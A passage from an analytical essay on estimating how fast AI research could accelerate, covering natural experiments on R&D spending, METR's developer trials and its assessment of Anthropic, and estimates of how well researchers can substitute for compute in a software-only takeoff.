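Later work looked for changes in research spending that were unrelated to how promising the research was. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2023) uses a change in British tax law. In 2008, the government raised the asset limit for its more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. The paper compares firms whose assets in 2007 were slightly below €86 million with firms slightly above it. The new limit didn't yet apply in 2007, so firms had little reason to adjust their assets to fall below it, and the two groups should have been alike in everything except the later tax relief.

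The relief roughly doubled research spending and raised patenting by about 60 percent. The elasticity of patents with respect to research is therefore about ln 1.6/ln 2, or 0.68. This comes closer to measuring λ than most of the older estimates do, because it measures how the flow of new ideas responds to effort while the stock of technology stays about the same.

It is probably too high for a whole field, because firms duplicate more of each other's work when an entire industry expands its research than when a few hundred firms do. The effect on spending was also unusually large. The study attributes this to smaller firms being short of cash, and such firms may have had good projects waiting.

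In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied research funding by five US federal agencies since the Second World War. They used the historical record to find budget changes whose causes were unrelated to the state of the economy, and followed productivity for years afterward. The implied return on nondefense research was 150 to 300 percent a year, and government-funded research accounted for about a quarter of postwar growth in business productivity. These returns are much higher than those in the firm regressions, partly because they include benefits to everyone who used the research.

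Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect of public research money on private patenting using the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health, which funded applications in some research areas but not equally good ones in others. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. This estimate measures the effect of small changes near the existing level of funding, so a forecaster can't use it to work out what a hundredfold increase would do.

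These studies make it very hard to argue that research spending merely follows progress, but they provide much less evidence about β. The British tax change altered research effort but barely changed the stock of knowledge, so it can't show how much harder research gets as knowledge accumulates. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the effect of accumulated research on productivity, which is closer to r but combines λ and β. To estimate β separately, an analyst would need an outside change in A, such as two similar fields where researchers in one had, by accident, already discovered much more.

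### Chip shortages and late data centers

AI forecasters would like a similar accident that changes a lab's compute. To be useful, it must affect measured progress only through the compute available for research.

US export controls offer an imperfect natural experiment. In October 2022, the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. An analyst could compare Chinese labs with American ones before and after the restrictions. But the government chose its target because of Chinese progress in AI, and Chinese companies could stockpile chips or rent them abroad, so their actual compute is uncertain. The controls also gave Chinese labs a strong reason to look for algorithms that need less compute. Since A measures that kind of efficiency, the controls may raise measured progress directly.

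This effect could hide most of the slowdown from losing compute. Suppose λ is 1/2 and compute supplies two thirds of research effort, so that halving compute slows progress by 21 percent. If the shortage also leads researchers to work on compute-saving methods, and this raises measured progress by 20 percent, the net slowdown is only 5 percent. The analyst would then estimate the elasticity of progress with respect to compute as 0.07 instead of 0.33.

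A worldwide chip shortage is less politically targeted, but it affects every lab at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that happened that year. Comparing labs helps only if suppliers ration chips in a way unrelated to the labs' prospects. But suppliers have good reasons to favor customers who pay in advance or look likely to become huge, and these are often the labs with the most promising research.

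Delays at individual data centers are better, especially when the cause is local, such as a storm or the late delivery of an electrical transformer. But the lab usually learns of the delay in advance and can move its most valuable experiments to other machines. A late cluster may also postpone a large training run, which would make the next model less capable even if research were unaffected. The analyst therefore needs a measure of software efficiency that excludes training compute.

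Small shocks also require many repetitions. If a delay leaves a lab with 30 percent less research compute than planned, progress slows by about 11 percent, assuming λ is 1/2 and compute accounts for two thirds of effort. If an analyst can measure the rate of progress before and during each delay, with an error of 30 percent in each measurement, it would take about 50 delays for the average effect to reach twice its standard error. Cluster delays may be the cleanest shocks available, but there won't be 50 well-documented ones any time soon.

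### Experiments inside a lab

Labs can run experiments rather than wait for accidental changes in their inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and experiment compute. A randomly assigned budget can't depend on how good a team's ideas are, so simultaneity wouldn't bias the result.

The experiment would have to be large or drastic, because research results vary so much. Suppose the log of a team's output has a standard deviation of 1, so a fairly good team produces 2.7 times as much as a typical one, and the elasticity of output with respect to compute is 1/3. If half the teams get twice as much compute as the rest, the lab needs about 300 teams for the effect to be twice its standard error. If half get ten times as much, 40 teams are enough. Few labs would want to give 20 teams a tenth of the compute the others get for several months, which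 is presumably why Cunningham and colleagues call the idea expensive.

Even a successful trial would not quite measure λ for the lab. Teams with small budgets can copy what the others discover, which shrinks the difference between them. On the other hand, the trial misses some of the duplication that λ is supposed to represent, because a single team with more compute can pursue ideas nobody else is working on, while a whole lab with more compute will run more overlapping experiments.

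Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI researchers as a cheaper substitute for human ones. They would also make possible an experiment that no one can do with people. A lab could start many copies of the same model on the same problem with different amounts of compute, and no copy would remember what the others had found. It could also start some copies from the methods of 2019 and others from the methods of 2024, which would give direct evidence about β. But today's models learned about the later discoveries in training, so progress from the 2019 starting point would look too easy and β would look too high.

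The cheapest option on Cunningham and colleagues' list is to ask research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the average answers are 1.15, 1.3 and 1.6 times the current rate. Doubling both inputs doubles effort, so λ is the base-2 logarithm of 1.6, or 0.68. If σ were 1, the answer for doubling both would be the product of the other two, about 1.5. The higher answer of 1.6 means that doubling one input raises the proportional gain from doubling the other, which puts σ below 1.

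Managers make budget decisions like these, so their answers could be better than an outsider's guess. But few have seen staff double while compute stayed fixed. And if they all read the same forecasts, surveying more managers won't reduce the error much.

### Faster tasks and faster research

Most of the direct evidence so far concerns how much AI helps individuals. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

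That trial tested tools that are now well out of date, and METR believes developers gained more from AI by early 2026. Its attempt to measure the gain shows how quickly this kind of experiment can stop working. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time they recorded for each task was unreliable. The raw results suggested some speed-up, but METR describes them as very weak evidence of its size.

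Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but their results are less reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI let them work three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at 1.4x to 2x depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

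Speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately. For example, a researcher might spend five hours a day writing code and five hours deciding what to test. If AI makes coding ten times faster and the researcher keeps the same schedule, they write ten times as much code.

| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could you do your old work? | 10 hours / 5.5 hours | 1.8x |
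| How much more valuable is your work? (Cobb-Douglas, equal weights) | √10 | 3.2x |
| How long would your current work take without AI? | 55 hours / 10 hours | 5.5x |

The last figure is so high because it counts all the extra code at the time it would have taken to write by hand, including code that nobody would have spent that long on. METR's example is an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time to build by hand but isn't very important to the project. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's internal surveys often have this last question in mind. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged the company's survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

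Output data can replace self-reports, but only with a model of how code contributes to research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa calculated that a researcher's total output would then rise by a factor of √8, or 2.8x, if coding used to take half of the researcher's time and the Cobb-Douglas form holds.

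Changing the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work hardly affects this. If researchers divide their time efficiently, the same eightfold increase implies a gain of 2.7x with an elasticity of 1/2 and 2.9x with an elasticity of 2. If each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code, an efficient researcher's code output could at most double, so the eightfold increase is evidence against that case. The share of time that coding used to take matters more. If it was only a quarter, the Cobb-Douglas gain is 1.7x.

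Kwa assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. If agents write longer programs for the same job, or researchers merge many experiments that produce nothing useful, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

These numbers measure changes in inputs, not elasticities of research progress. A gain of 2.8x means that each researcher supplies 2.8 times as much labor, and a forecaster still needs λ to calculate how much that speeds up progress. If labor has a weight of one third in research effort, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.8^(1/6), or about 1.19, when λ is 1/2, and by a factor of about 1.41 when λ is 1.

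The distinction also helps in checking large claims. Anthropic staff estimated their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff, working without AI, could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

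### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can also measure whether the company's models are improving faster, instead of studying individual researchers. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal benchmark scores, data on compute and staff, and about fifteen interviews. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

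| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. The second row shows how much the answer depends on choices such as how to model the difficulty of tasks, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, so an analyst who relied on public releases would have missed part of the acceleration.

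METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, with a subjective estimate of about 80 percent. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Without that evidence, the public case is a before-and-after comparison at one company, which can't separate the effects of changes that happened together. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with an earlier acceleration across the industry, because within a few months developers had increased reinforcement learning, begun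 using more compute to run each model and introduced models that reason step by step.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold acceleration as a threshold. In August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Estimates from the benchmark data range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't establish whether the acceleration was above or below 2.

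The acceleration also applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train models on and to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since tested models on research tasks that require more judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If progress depends on choosing good research questions, faster gains on benchmarks may overstate how much closer AI is to doing research by itself.

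An estimate of overall acceleration is still more informative about research progress than a task speed-up is, and some forecasters have used it to work backward to the contribution of labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If software normally supplies half of the growth in capabilities and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. If it normally supplies two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x. She then gives labor and experiment compute equal weight and squares that range, which implies that AI has sped up research labor by 4x to 9x.

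Squaring is correct only if λ is 1. If λ is 1/2, the same acceleration requires raising the range to the fourth power, which gives 16x to 81x. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10x, because progress gets harder as software improves, and notes that this fits informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The polls are weak support for the estimate, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

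Taken at face value, the two figures could provide an estimate of λ from a sudden increase in effort. If a twelvefold gain in labor makes software improve two to three times as fast, λ is 0.56 to 0.88 when labor has a weight of one half, and 0.84 to 1.33 when it has a weight of one third. Anthropic could measure the least reliable number in this calculation by giving its next internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others.

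## Whether researchers can replace compute

Giving half of a lab's teams a better model would show what extra labor is worth at the lab's current ratio of labor to compute. A software-only takeoff would change that ratio enormously. How quickly extra labor would lose its value depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Economists have spent decades estimating σ for capital and labor in ordinary production, and AI forecasters face the same main difficulty.

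### Why prices and quantities are not enough

A lab that minimizes its costs buys more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If nothing else changes, σ measures how strong that response is. With a σ of 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to compute prices raises compute per researcher by 2 percent.

But the usefulness of the inputs also changes. Suppose each unit of compute does B_K units of useful work and each unit of labor does B_L. Putting B_K K and B_L L into the constant-elasticity formula, and setting the ratio of marginal products equal to the ratio of prices, gives

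$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{p_L}{p_K} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{B_K}{B_L}$$

Economists call a change in B_K/B_L biased technical change because it favors one input over the other. Nobody observes this bias directly. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that an analyst can't separate σ from the bias without assuming something about how the bias behaves.

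The problem is easiest to see when everything grows steadily. Let k be the growth rate of compute per researcher, p the growth rate of wages relative to compute prices, and b the growth rate of B_K/B_L. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{k+b}{p+b}$$

Suppose k is 0.8 a year and p is 0.4. If b is zero, σ is 2. If compute becomes more useful relative to labor at 0.4 a year (b = 0.4), σ is 1.5. If it becomes less useful at 1.2 a year (b = −1.2), σ is 0.5. All three cases fit the data perfectly, but compute is a bottleneck only in the last.

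*Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* is more optimistic. It uses simulations with known true values to show that an analyst can recover both σ and the bias under some conditions. Fitting the production function together with the equations for input demand worked better than fitting a single equation. Doing this for AI labs would require a measure of each lab's research output, which nobody has.

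### The speed limit implied by factories

Without good estimates for AI, forecasters have borrowed estimates for capital and labor. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put σ at about 0.7 for US manufacturing. A 2022 meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues found an average of 0.9 across 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their estimate fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and favored the data and methods they considered best. Estimates in the literature are mostly below 1, but 0.3 and 0.9 have very different implications for a takeoff.

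When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Set both inputs to 1 today, so that γ is compute's current weight in research. As labor grows without limit, its term in the constant-elasticity formula shrinks to zero, and what remains is

$$I_{\max} = \gamma^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = \left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With equal weights, the ceiling on effort, as a multiple of today's level, is 2 to the power σ/(1 − σ). If σ is 5/7, or about 0.71, the power is 2.5 and the ceiling is 5.7. If σ is 5/6, or about 0.83, the power is 5 and the ceiling is 32.

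| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labor, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, compute weight 2/3 | Ceiling, compute weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 | 243 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 1 | 32 | none | none | none |

The ceiling depends nearly as much on the weights as on σ. At a σ of 0.83, it falls from 32 to 7.6 if compute makes up two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess.

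These ceilings apply to effort, and the rate of progress rises only with effort to the power λ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that the bottleneck is weaker than these estimates suggest. It treats effort and the rate of progress as the same, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If λ is 1/2, a 32x ceiling on effort limits the speed-up in software progress to 5.7x.

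Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, argued that a σ of 0.7 would end any software-only takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure where the tenfold figure came from, but the Jones equation gives a similar one. Acceleration stops when r times labor's share of effort falls to 1. If σ is 0.7, the starting weights are equal and r is 3, this happens after a fivefold gain in efficiency. For the acceleration to last through a tenfold gain, r would have to be about 3.7, higher than most estimates for AI software.

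### Whether the factory estimates are a fair prior

Most estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, according to Forethought, while a takeoff would raise the ratio of labor to compute by several orders of magnitude. Economists use the constant-elasticity formula mainly because it is convenient, and no one has tested it over so wide a range. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.7, but it doesn't show that σ is higher. Substitution could get harder as the ratio becomes more extreme, for instance once AI researchers have designed every experiment as well as possible.

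Davidson's argument about time horizons does support a higher elasticity of substitution. Most studies measure what happens within about a year, and estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't do much with a sudden influx of workers at first but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of labor and capital. This takes factories years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, because finding out which new research methods work could take a lot of experiments.

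Factory data also describe the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Taken literally, this exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 even without superhuman researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but skill could plausibly get around a bottleneck that more workers can't, because better researchers pick better experiments.

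Davidson then infers σ from the maximum speed-up that unlimited researchers could produce. He considers a maximum below 10x implausible, and one below 30x somewhat implausible, because they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every part of the code. He therefore puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. This mostly restates an intuition about compute bottlenecks as a value of σ, but it's a useful check on the lowest estimates. A σ of 0.3 would mean that unlimited researchers of any quality could raise effort by only a third, which is very hard to believe of an AI lab.

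Davidson also says that a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 make similar predictions until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table above suggests that they diverge sooner, since with 1,000 times the labor, effort is 10 times today's level if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

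### Four labs and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed numbers with data from AI labs. They assumed that each lab chooses its staff and its research compute to get a given amount of research done as cheaply as possible. If there is no biased technical change, the last term of the demand equation drops out:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{p_L}{p_K}$$

The slope from a regression of compute per employee on relative prices gives σ. The regression includes a fixed effect for each lab. The paper assumes that AI systems did no research before 2025, and describes this assumption as borderline for 2024.

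The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. (Those years add up to 25 lab-years, although the regressions use 27.) Each series needed some guesswork:

| Series | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts | Includes product and operations staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by lab and year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a lab released no major model |
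| Research compute | One third of training compute | Based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, otherwise job postings and salary websites | Estimated for most lab-years outside DeepMind |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates per unit of computation | Requires a guess about which chips each lab used |

The regression gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs responded by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. With a σ below 1 and no bias, the share would have fallen.

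However, a researcher in 2024 may have needed far more compute per experiment than one in 2014, because the models had grown. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest models. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute T, times a constant that allows for some extrapolation from smaller runs. The equation becomes

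$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{p_L}{p_K} + (1-\sigma)\ln T$$

The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Near-frontier experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of computation got cheaper.

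Whitfill and Wu then varied the sample and the method. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data, except in the last row, where they allow only for correlation within each lab.

| Version | Observations | σ, compute as the input | σ, frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
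| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Alternative price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The instrument in the last row addresses simultaneity. If researchers become better at using compute, a lab may bid up their wages and buy more compute per researcher at the same time, and this would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price ratio that varies with wages for skilled workers in each lab's area. They argue that local wages shouldn't otherwise affect how a global AI company does research.

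The results barely changed, but the instrument does little to correct for biased technical change. With lab fixed effects, it relies on changes in local wages over time, and a steady rise in wages is hard to tell apart from anything else that trended over the same decade. The instrument is also fairly weak in the second model. Its first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well local wages predict the price ratio, is 9.9, just below the conventional minimum of 10.

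### What the second model measures

A more basic problem is that Whitfill and Wu set research compute, K, to a third of training compute, T, in every lab and every year. This makes ln(K/L) equal to ln T − ln L − ln 3, so the second regression has training compute on both sides. Subtracting ln T from both sides leaves the estimate of σ unchanged and turns the regression into one that explains headcount by relative prices and training compute.

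The −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was about 0.1 percent higher when wages were 1 percent higher relative to compute prices. It contains no information about how labs adjusted their research compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the fixed ratio holds the number of frontier experiments constant and could make this estimate badly wrong.

The overlap also inflates the fit. The second regression has an R² of 0.982, compared with 0.857 for the first, but much of this fit comes from having training compute on both sides of the regression. If headcount were random and varied a fifth as much as training compute (in logs), training compute alone would give an R² of 0.96.

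Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical argument for the second model: if the first were right, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change the coefficient on prices. This test would be reasonable if they had measured research compute separately. But their control is a component of the variable they want to explain, so adding it can change the coefficient even if the first model is correct.

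The ratio of one third is also doubtful. Final training runs took an estimated 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies a ratio of nine to one, 27 times as high. The two sources may count experiments differently. A constant error of any size would change the constant term but not σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would bias both estimates.

The standard errors are also less reliable than they look. Clustering by lab allows errors within each lab to be related, but it works well only with dozens of clusters. Here there are four, two of which contribute only a few observations. A common rough correction is to multiply the standard error by 3.2 instead of 2 for a 95 percent interval. With the simulated standard errors, this gives intervals of 0.5 to 4.7 for the first model and −1.4 to 1.2 for the second, both of which include 1.

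### One set of trends, several values of σ

The two models give different results because they use different assumptions about biased technical change. The first sets b to zero. The second sets b to minus the growth rate of training compute, on the assumption that each unit of compute becomes less useful at that rate.

The estimate of 0.89 uses an alternative price of compute, based on a third assumption, that better software makes experiments cheaper. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, the log of the effective price of compute falls by an extra 1.04 a year. Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below 1 and within one standard error of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case.

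However, the adjustment appears to apply only to the price. If better software makes each chip do more, it also raises the effective quantity of compute, which belongs on the left side of the regression. The published estimates allow a rough correction. If every series followed a smooth trend, k/p is 2.58 and k/(p + 1.04) is 0.89, so k is about 1.42 and p about 0.55. Adjusting both the quantity and the price gives

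$$\sigma = \frac{1.42+1.04}{0.55+1.04} \approx 1.5$$

On these trends, cheaper experiments bring the estimate closer to 1 but can't push it below 1.

The same trends give a more sensible estimate of σ for frontier experiments. In theory, the coefficient on ln T must equal 1 − σ, but the regression estimates it freely. If we impose that restriction, σ is the growth rate of headcount divided by the growth rate of a frontier run's cost relative to wages. If headcount grew 50 percent a year, σ is 0.32, and if it doubled every year, σ is 0.44. Researchers and experiments are still complements, but extra researchers now have some value.

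More generally, suppose the compute needed for one useful experiment grows at some rate m, so that b is −m:

| Yearly growth in the compute one useful experiment needs | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7x | Above 1 |
| 1.7x to 4.1x | Negative, so no valid value |
| Above 4.1x | Between 0 and 1 |

In the middle range, labs bought more experiments per employee even though experiments became more expensive relative to wages, which contradicts the assumption that labs minimize costs with a constant σ. The boundaries are approximate because they come from two regression coefficients rather than the underlying data. They still imply that σ is below 1 only if useful experiments at these labs grew by more than about 4x a year, which is nearly as fast as the largest training runs or faster.

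Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". They note it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, and the two models differ on this point.

### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated σ without prices, as a check on their study of computer vision models. They compared models published at around the same time and related each one's improvement over a standard baseline to its training compute C and its authors' human capital S. They used a neural network to estimate human capital from the authors' publication records.

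In their main model, 1 percent more compute raised the rate of progress by 0.15 to 0.18 percent, and 1 percent more human capital raised it by 0.28 to 0.30 percent. To test the assumption that σ is 1, they added a term for the imbalance between the inputs:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma\beta\,(\ln S - \ln C)^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

In this formula only, γ and β are the elasticities for human capital and compute. If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, and an unbalanced project does worse than its inputs would otherwise suggest. Refitting the models to 10,000 resampled data sets produced estimates of σ that clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

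Comparing models from the same period is an advantage, because a gradual change in the usefulness of compute affects them all. But the tight clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the extra term is an approximation that works best when σ is already close to 1. The estimate also depends on the units used for human capital, since changing them alters γ and β but not the coefficient on the squared term. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit.

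The compute figure also leaves out failed experiments, which account for much of the compute a frontier lab uses for research. The result shows that better teams could partly make up for smaller training runs in computer vision between 2012 and 2021. It is weaker evidence about whether a lab with a million AI researchers could manage with today's chips.

Other forecasters assume a value of σ, sometimes for a different pair of inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments become a bottleneck, but leaves experiment compute out of its model. It assumes a σ between 0 and 1, but that σ describes how well one research task can replace another, so it isn't evidence about how well researchers can replace compute.

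### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

If labs can learn what they need from small experiments, fixed compute is a much weaker constraint. Davidson, of Forethought, uses a historical argument to support the view that they can. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

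The argument has two gaps. A leading lab could keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments by spending more, even as the worldwide number fell. Older inventions such as the Transformer also keep adding to measured progress as training runs grow, so measured progress could stay steady even if research was held back.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports evidence that much algorithmic progress depends on compute. His team divided algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute, then tested several on a language model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of GPT-2. Three advances that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved nothing in training at this size but became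 important in much larger models. Josephson cites gains of 10x to 50x from the Transformer at large scale, and he suggests that advances that need a lot of compute may account for about 99 percent of the total gain so far.

This is good evidence that the largest gains appear at large scale, but researchers may not need large experiments to find them. The inventors of the Transformer trained their biggest model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues compared several model sizes, so they could see the Transformer's advantage growing even among very small models. A patient lab with plenty of labor could make the same kind of comparison, though it would miss the trend if it tested each idea at only one small size.

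This looks easier in hindsight because Gundlach and colleagues knew which design had won. A lab choosing among a thousand untested ideas would sometimes extrapolate wrongly. Josephson also replies to Davidson that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, a huge amount of compute by the standards of a few years ago. On this view, the experiments that guide labs have grown, even though labs don't need constant frontier-scale runs. Labs could check their own records to see whether these experiments grew by 4x a year, as a σ below 1 would require in Whitfill and Wu's data.

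Josephson's other example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, supports both sides. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. A lab with limited hardware evidently found large savings, which suggests that ingenuity can replace compute. But Josephson notes that the model's most important techniques work best at scale, and a lab without thousands of chips might not have been able to test them.

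He acknowledges that his tests have limits. The model was small, the team sorted the advances partly by which published models had used them, and they didn't study post-training, where labs often run many experiments on smaller models.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

During a takeoff, better software may let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere in software may do little to reduce the compute that experiments need.

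The disagreement depends on one more exponent, e. Suppose the number of useful experiments per chip rises as A^e, while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If e is 1, both inputs double whenever A doubles, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The takeoff condition is then r > 1, and compute is no longer a separate bottleneck.

If e is less than 1 and σ is below 1, experiments grow more slowly than labor and eventually limit effort, which then rises as A^e. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

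$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{e\lambda-\beta}$$

so growth keeps accelerating only if e × r is greater than 1. For an r of 2, e has to exceed one half. In the Cobb-Douglas case the condition is r(1 − γ + γe) > 1, and with compute's weight at two thirds and r at 2, an e above one quarter is enough. For an r of 0.96, Ho and Whitfill's estimate from lab inputs, no e up to 1 is enough in either case.

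Whitfill and Wu's frontier model implies an e of zero. Better algorithms make a large training run and a small experiment more efficient by the same proportion, so the number of experiments near the frontier doesn't change. This assumption is reasonable if labs always use their efficiency gains to train more capable models. But a lab that wanted faster research could keep its models at the same capability for a while, train them with less and less compute, and use the compute it saved to run more experiments. This would work only as long as the lab could still learn how to build better models from experiments on today's models.

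A value of exactly 1 is also unlikely. Experiments mostly use compute to train models, while AI systems doing research use it to run, and training and running models needn't become more efficient at the same rate. Some experiments also have to be large because researchers are studying the effects of scale.

No one has estimated e. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. At the frontier, such a test needs a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies could start more cheaply by publishing how often their small-scale tests correctly identified the right method for a large run, and how much compute the tests used each year.

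## Applying estimates from human research to automated research

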